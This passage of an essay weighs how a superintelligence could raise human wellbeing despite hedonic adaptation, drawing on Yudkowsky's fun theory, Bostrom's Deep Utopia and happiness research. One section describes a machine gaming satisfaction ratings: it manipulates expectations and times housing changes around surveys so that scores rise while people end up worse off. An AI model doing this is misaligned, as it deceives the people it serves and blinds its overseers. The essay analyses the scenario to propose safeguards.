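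The superintelligence would need to be sure it could sustain any improvement, because people suffer when they lose what they are used to. It also couldn't give everyone the advantage over their neighbours that a lottery gives a winner. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two billionaires who both want the biggest yacht in the world, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy both.

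### Removing the harms people adapt to least

People recover slowly, if at all, from severe disability, and many stay dissatisfied for as long as they are out of work. A superintelligence could start by relieving harms like these. Complete disability lowered life satisfaction by 1.20 SD in the German survey, while $100,000 raised it by 0.037 SD in the Swedish one. A cure that reversed the whole loss would add about as much satisfaction as giving $100,000 to each of 32 people. The comparison is rough, but even if 32 were five times too high, a cure would still add as much satisfaction as giving that sum to each of several people.

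Adaptation is less of a threat to relieving suffering than to other ways of improving people's lives. Someone cured of chronic pain will soon take comfort for granted and return to their usual level of happiness, which is good if that is the level they had before the pain began. But the cure may restore less than this if the illness has changed them. Similarly, some people who lose their jobs remain less satisfied than before even after they find work again.

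The benefit could be hard to see in national figures. If 1 per cent of people are completely disabled, curing all of them would raise the average by only 0.012 SD. Researchers would have to compare two groups of more than 100,000 people each to detect that reliably. A superintelligence that judged its work by national averages might therefore stop curing disability, even though that is one of the best things it could do.

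*A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that removing suffering leaves an emptiness that leads to boredom. Bostrom is less worried, and told Clearer Thinking that getting rid of the bad things in life might be reason enough to want a utopia, whatever else it contained. His view seems better, because boredom would have to be terrible to outweigh the harm of disability, and a superintelligence could deal with boredom separately.

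### Improvement spread over time

Once a superintelligence has removed the worst harms, it might try to keep satisfaction from fading by making life a little better every year. Yudkowsky examined this idea in a series of blog posts on his fun theory in 2008 and 2009. One of the theory's questions, according to the reference page *Fun Theory*, is whether people would ever run out of fun.

*Continuous Improvement* (Yudkowsky, 2009) accepts that evolution probably had no reason to make people content, and asks whether a person's life could improve fast enough that each gain arrives before they get used to the last one.

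The difficulty is Weber's law, the finding that people sense a change in weight or brightness only if it is a large enough proportion of the original. Someone who can just feel 20 grams added to one kilo needs 40 grams added to two kilos. If satisfaction works the same way, improvements must compound to remain noticeable. At 2 per cent a year, conditions after t years must be 1.02^t times as good as at the start.

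| Yearly improvement | After 80 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2,000 times | 14,000 times | 2.5 × 10^41 times |
| 2 per cent | 4.9 times | 7.2 times | 400 million times |
| 0.1 per cent | 1.08 times | 1.1 times | 2.7 times |
| A fixed amount (2 per cent of the starting level) | 2.6 times | 3 times | 21 times |

An improvement of 2 per cent a year is manageable over an ordinary lifetime. Income per American grew at about that rate between 1959 and 2008. Over a thousand years, however, it compounds to a life 400 million times better, which is hard to imagine. Yudkowsky supposes that the value a mind can enjoy grows with the cube of its size. At 2 per cent a year, the mind would then have to become ten times larger every 350 years, and after about 28,000 years it would need every atom in the observable universe.

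Yudkowsky takes seriously the economist Robin Hanson's point that no known law limits how much value one atom can have. A computer could use 64 bits to store an enormous number for the intensity of a pleasure, but he doubts that storing a larger number would make anyone feel more. Nobody knows enough about conscious experience to settle the question.

The calculation depends on people needing proportional gains and adapting to them completely. If part of every improvement lasts, the machine can stop improving things and people will still be better off than when it began. They will lose only the extra pleasure of things getting better. The supply problem is therefore serious for a strategy that depends on growth alone, but much less so for one that also provides good conditions.

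A commenter on *Continuous Improvement* suggests avoiding the problem by reducing a pleasure too slowly for anyone to notice, then raising it all at once. A machine could make a home 0.1 per cent worse every week for a year and then restore it, and the family might enjoy a 5 per cent improvement every year for ever. The home would never be better than it was at the start, and the family would probably be furious if they found out.

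### Whether to announce what is coming

A superintelligence that spreads improvements over time also has to decide how much to tell people about them in advance. In *Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises*, published on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky complains about a computer game that showed him every ability his character could later acquire. He got all the good news at once, then had a long wait during which his character seemed weak by comparison. He thinks people need hope, but that it should be vague, and that a complete guide to their own future would be one of the worst things a superintelligence could give them.

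He admits that he knows of no experiment to support this. The results on prediction error are consistent with his view, since unexpected winnings cheered up players of the phone game more than expected ones. So is Rayo and Becker's warning that people may adjust to an announced rise before it comes. But the phone game measured moods within minutes, and waiting can be pleasant. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises* mentions people who enjoy planning a holiday.

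Several game designers also disagreed with Yudkowsky under the original post. They argued that players who have to choose skills without knowing where they lead may later regret the choice and feel cheated by whoever hid the information. Another reader called goods withheld for the sake of a surprise "ersatz fun". Yudkowsky replied that the problem was choices that could not be undone, and that a better game would offer several ways to succeed. On that view, a superintelligence could withhold the details of a pleasant festival, but it should tell someone choosing a career everything it knows about where her choices might lead.

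These findings don't justify delaying things people badly need. *High Challenge* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes someone who has worked for twenty years on a cure for cancer, learning a great deal and making friends along the way, when an alien superintelligence offers a cure for thirty dollars. Yudkowsky thinks the researcher should take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs the fun of solving the problem. Gradual improvement suits luxuries and things that take time anyway, such as learning the cello.

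### Variety and challenge

The cancer cure is an exception to the main argument of *High Challenge*. Yudkowsky describes a future in which machines do all the work and people play computer games. The games require effort, so people get programs to play the difficult parts. Eventually they sit in front of a screen showing that they have won.

He concludes that a good future needs goals that are worth pursuing as well as worth reaching. Curing cancer is worth reaching, but the goal is finished once somebody has done it, while composing music can go on indefinitely. He uses a race to illustrate further conditions for an activity to be valuable. The other runners must be real, the runner must use their own skill and will, and no outside power may have arranged for that runner to win. A conscious person must also experience the race.

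Effort can become pointless if it never leads to anything new. *Complex Novelty* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as software and has his interests changed at random. He has spent 67 years studying the brain and has written more than 300 comic operas. Now he makes table legs. He has finished 162,329 and is entirely satisfied. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying because Peer learns nothing new from the last table leg.

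Learning makes life interesting but also uses up what there is to learn. Somebody who solves their first Rubik's Cube discovers several deep ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. A larger cube then has fewer surprises for them. Someone who becomes more intelligent runs out of interesting cubes sooner, but can also take on problems that were previously too hard. Yudkowsky thinks the gain in new problems is bigger than the loss, because humans seem to have many more ways to enjoy themselves than chimpanzees.

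Yudkowsky cites the Busy Beaver problem in mathematics as evidence that the supply of new puzzles might never run out, though he calls it suggestive rather than conclusive. The problem asks for the longest time that a simple computing machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. The answers for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. For five states the answer is 47,176,870, which nobody proved until 2024. No single method can find all the answers. Yudkowsky also concedes that many people would not want to spend eternity on such puzzles.

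One reader of *Complex Novelty* argued that if people could copy an insight into their brains, learning it the slow way would be a pretence, and solving yet another invented puzzle might be no better than making another table leg. Psychological evidence can't settle what is worthwhile, but it suggests that people probably need to feel competent and to have something worthwhile to do, whereas hard challenges and frequent novelty are preferences. A superintelligence should therefore offer difficult projects to people who want them and leave alone those who are content with gardening.

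### Bostrom on a world without practical problems

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do if a superintelligence had solved every practical problem and could also reshape human nature. He calls this condition post-instrumental because no practical purpose would require human effort. He compares practical necessity to an insect's outer skeleton. Paying the rent and brushing one's teeth may be tedious, but they give a life its shape, and it isn't obvious what would hold a person together without them.

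Hammerton's review *Deep Utopia* (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two versions of the problem. In one, shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope by developing a culture of leisure, with education that prepares them for hobbies, friendship, art and sport. Many retired people live well without a job, which gives that answer some support.

In deep redundancy, even hobbies lose their practical point. Tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept, and a machine could write a new language directly into their brains, so nobody would have to exercise or study. Bostrom's answer starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because the nearest thing they know is drugs. He adds "experience texture", meaning that the pleasure comes with rich content, such as appreciating beauty or understanding a difficult truth.

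People could also have artificial purposes. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but picking it up and dropping it in wouldn't achieve the goal, because the goal includes using a club. Likewise, someone in Bostrom's utopia could decide to cross a desert on foot, and a teleporter wouldn't make the walk pointless.

Bostrom treats interest as a separate value from enjoyment. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes his suggestion that a few decades of study might exhaust what is interesting in Shakespeare, but that the pleasure of a cup of tea is renewable. Someone's 162,330th cup, on their 200th birthday, may be as good as one a century earlier. Research on satiation supports his point about tea, since small pleasures recover after a rest. Insights don't recover this way, because a person can't discover the same thing twice without forgetting it in between.

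A life that had stopped developing need not be monotonous. Bostrom compares it to a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns from the same few pieces. He also points out that adults learn far less in a year, relative to what they know, than a one-year-old does, and that most don't find this unbearable. If interest depended only on the rate of discovery, everyone's life would become less interesting from infancy onward.

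Meaning is harder to provide. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must produce something of value in the world. Nobody could do that if machines did everything better. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and he develops his own theory, in which this can be enough for a meaningful life. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never works out how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a loss of meaning. Adaptation research can't answer this either, because it is a question about how to value different goods, which surveys don't measure.

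### Changing the capacity to adapt

The philosopher David Pearce has argued since *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that better conditions alone will never make people lastingly happier, because their brains return them to an inherited level of happiness. He wants to raise that level biologically, so that people would still have better and worse days, but even the worse ones would feel wonderful by today's standards. In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky hesitates to remove adaptation because he worries that good events may get part of their quality from comparison with lesser ones, and that removing it is "perilously close to tampering with Boredom itself".

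Raising the baseline and removing adaptation would have different effects, which the simple model can show if it includes a baseline c:

feeling = c + (x − r)

As before, x is a person's circumstances and r is the reference level that moves towards them. Suppose somebody's circumstances improve by 10. Normally they feel 10 and then drift back to 0. If the machine raises the baseline c by 5, they feel 15 and drift back to 5, and they still respond to every later change. If it stops r from moving, they feel 10 forever. But a widow whose circumstances worsened by 10 would also feel as bad for the rest of her life as she did in the first week, so the machine would have to remove adaptation to good events only.

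This may explain why Yudkowsky, after hesitating over adaptation, says later in the same post that he would delete the genetic set point "without a qualm". One reader was appalled, because they thought their own low baseline made them create things and was part of who they were. A machine that respected people's wishes would have to let both decide for themselves.

People could also lose adaptation without losing boredom. Another reader describes boredom as growing tired of rereading the same book every day, and adaptation as getting a new book every day and no longer being excited about it. Danckert (2023) treats boredom as a call to action, which suggests it is worth keeping. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky proposes that people should never tire of their deepest values or of basic processes such as breathing, and should seek novelty in everything in between. A superintelligence that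 followed this proposal might let someone tire of a puzzle but not of their children.

Natural cases show that a very different baseline is possible. In 2019 researchers described Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with rare genetic changes who feels almost no pain or anxiety. She had worked as a teacher and raised a family, but she had often burned herself without noticing. Her case alone can't show what would happen if a whole population were like her. People who are always near the top of their scale might also find it hard to choose between good options, as Rayo and Becker's forager does in a run of good seasons.

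### Which parts of fun theory rest on evidence

Yudkowsky wrote his posts before the large Swedish lottery study and the cash trials. The posts combine guesses, findings about adaptation, and judgements about what makes a life good. Later research affects each of these differently.

| Claim | What it rests on | How it stands now |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners end up hardly happier than other people | Adaptation research (the 1978 study) | Weaker, because that study was too small and later winners stayed more satisfied with their lives |
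| People may drift back to a genetic level whatever their environment | Twin studies | Weaker, because a heritable trait can change with conditions |
| Lasting falls in happiness are commoner than lasting rises | Adaptation research | Broadly supported by the findings on disability and unemployment |
| People may need proportional gains year after year | Weber's law, which concerns the senses | Untested for satisfaction over long periods |
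| A surprise pleases more than an announced gift | Yudkowsky's guess | Some support over minutes, none over years |
| A life without new things to learn is hardly worth having | Partly a guess about people, partly a value judgement | Many people are content with routine |
| Victory, effort and loved ones must be real | A value judgement | Evidence about happiness can't confirm or refute it |

The findings weaken the claims that make endless improvement seem necessary. If good conditions have some lasting effect, people don't need an exponentially better life to stay happier than they were at the start. The findings affect Yudkowsky's case for challenge less, because he would object to Peer's life even if Peer stayed happy forever.

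### Difficulty that a guardian has arranged

If a man spent a year repairing a bridge and then learned that a superintelligence had broken it to give him something to do, he would probably feel that he had wasted the year. This is a serious objection to any plan to give people artificial challenges. Keeping the secret wouldn't answer it, because the man wanted to be useful and he wouldn't have been.

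Telling people that a challenge is artificial deals with much of the problem. Golfers know that nobody needs the ball in the hole, and mountaineers know that a helicopter could take them to the top, but they enjoy the activity because they care about doing it under the rules. The bridge is different because its value lay in the result. A machine could therefore offer challenges that people know to be artificial, let them choose, and never stage an emergency. It would also have to avoid fixing the outcome. If it secretly weakened a chess opponent so that a player won half of her games, her victories would not meet the condition that no outside power arranged them.

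Being needed is harder to arrange. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* mentions Bostrom's idea of a "gift of purpose", in which a friend asks for something that only one person can do. In Astral Codex Ten's version, someone vows to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest. The reviewer finds this gimmicky and thinks a sporting contest that a whole community cares about would be more natural. He also doubts that sport would stay exciting if a computer could predict every result from the players' genes and training.

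Yudkowsky (2002) considered the same difficulty in *Singularity Fun Theory*. He wondered whether a hardship is real if the person could switch it off, and whether someone who helps them is only solving an artificial problem. One of his answers was to remove the feeling that only unavoidable hardship counts. That would work, but it changes people's minds to suit the arrangement, which fun theory was supposed to avoid where possible.

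A better reply is to leave people some tasks that no robot can do for them. Bostrom's examples include keeping a religious fast and honouring a grandmother's wish that her descendants remember her. He also suggests zones where the machine doesn't intervene, so that a climber who falls may die. People would then have to decide whether a climber who had promised not to call for rescue could do so anyway. The reviewer on Astral Codex Ten points out that arguing about such rules is politics, which would remain a real activity with consequences.

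### A machine scored on people's ratings

If people judge the machine by how satisfied they say they are, it may learn to raise their reported satisfaction. It could change how people use the rating scale, or lower their expectations until almost anything made them happy by Daswani and Leike's definition.

The machine could even exploit the timing of the survey. Take the simple model with one period a month and a = 0.5, and a family that is fully used to a home worth 10. Every January the machine moves them to a home worth 5, and every December it moves them back, just before the annual survey. By then they have got used to the worse home, so the return gives them a feeling of 5, while a family left alone would feel 0. The machine therefore gets a better score than one that left them alone. But from the second year on, the good and bad feelings add up to zero over the year, and if losses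 hurt 2.25 times as much as gains please, the family is about 6 points worse off each year.

Random timing would prevent this particular trick. People could also keep the survey out of the machine's control and check the ratings against other measures, since raising them all without improving people's lives would be harder.

A very capable machine might still find a way to inflate people's satisfaction ratings. The best safeguard is probably to use the ratings as evidence and give the machine a different goal, such as curing diseases and building what people ask for, while banning it from managing their expectations. If satisfaction then fell while conditions improved, people would know that something had gone wrong. They would lose this warning if the machine's task were to keep ratings high.

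### Whether satisfaction is the right aim

In the 1980s the economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live in lasting deprivation learn to want little and take pleasure in small mercies. Their contentment doesn't make the deprivation acceptable. If Sen is right, a machine told to maximise satisfaction could succeed simply by teaching people to be content with a bare room. Peer's table legs illustrate the same objection in a more comfortable setting. So does Yudkowsky's example of a person in love with what is really an unfeeling chatbot, who may never find out but still lacks something they wanted.

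The best defence of satisfaction is that people adapt much less than the objection supposes. Afghans rate their lives at 1.45 out of 10 on average, and unemployed and disabled people often remain dissatisfied for years, so ratings do reflect a great deal of deprivation. Some people who live on little also seem to have good lives. Communities that rate their lives above 8 with hardly any money may have close families, useful work and no wish for more. A superintelligence that insisted on improving their lives because they ought to be dissatisfied could do real damage.

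Still, this defence works only for minds that have not been altered. A machine that could make anyone content with anything would break the link between satisfaction and the conditions that normally produce it. People would then have to say what they value besides feeling satisfied, such as knowing the truth, keeping their friends or being free to leave. These are moral choices, and the machine could find out what people think about them but couldn't determine the right answers from satisfaction ratings.

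### Conditions that nobody has lived in

The studies cover a narrow range of lives. The best lottery evidence concerns comfortable Swedes, the houses in the TECHO trial measured 18 square metres, and no study has followed anyone for 200 years. Extrapolating the results over centuries gives impossible values. According to the Swedish estimates, doubling a household's income raises life satisfaction by half a point on a 10-point scale. Someone who starts at 7 would reach 10 after six doublings, which takes about 210 years if income grows by 2 per cent a year. After a thousand years, the predicted gain would be 14 points, which is more than the whole scale.

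People's intuitions about futures so far from ordinary life are also unreliable. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that a world with one improvement, such as the end of childhood leukaemia, is easy to welcome, but that a world with all of them at once begins to seem unattractive. This reaction could be a warning or a failure of imagination, which Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) suggests is behind much of the criticism of such futures. A medieval peasant who dreamed of endless food and rest would not have guessed that people with plenty to eat would worry about having too little to do.

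A superintelligence doesn't have to extrapolate far from existing research if it goes step by step. Curing known diseases and housing people properly would keep it close to conditions that researchers have studied. For less familiar changes, it could start with volunteers and with changes they can reverse. When it can't help everyone at once, it could choose the order by lottery, as the housing charity TECHO did within each settlement, and compare those who have received help with those still waiting. With about 1,600 people in each group, it could reliably detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Finding out whether an effect lasts ten years would still take ten years, and by then most of the people waiting should have received help, which would leave few for comparison.
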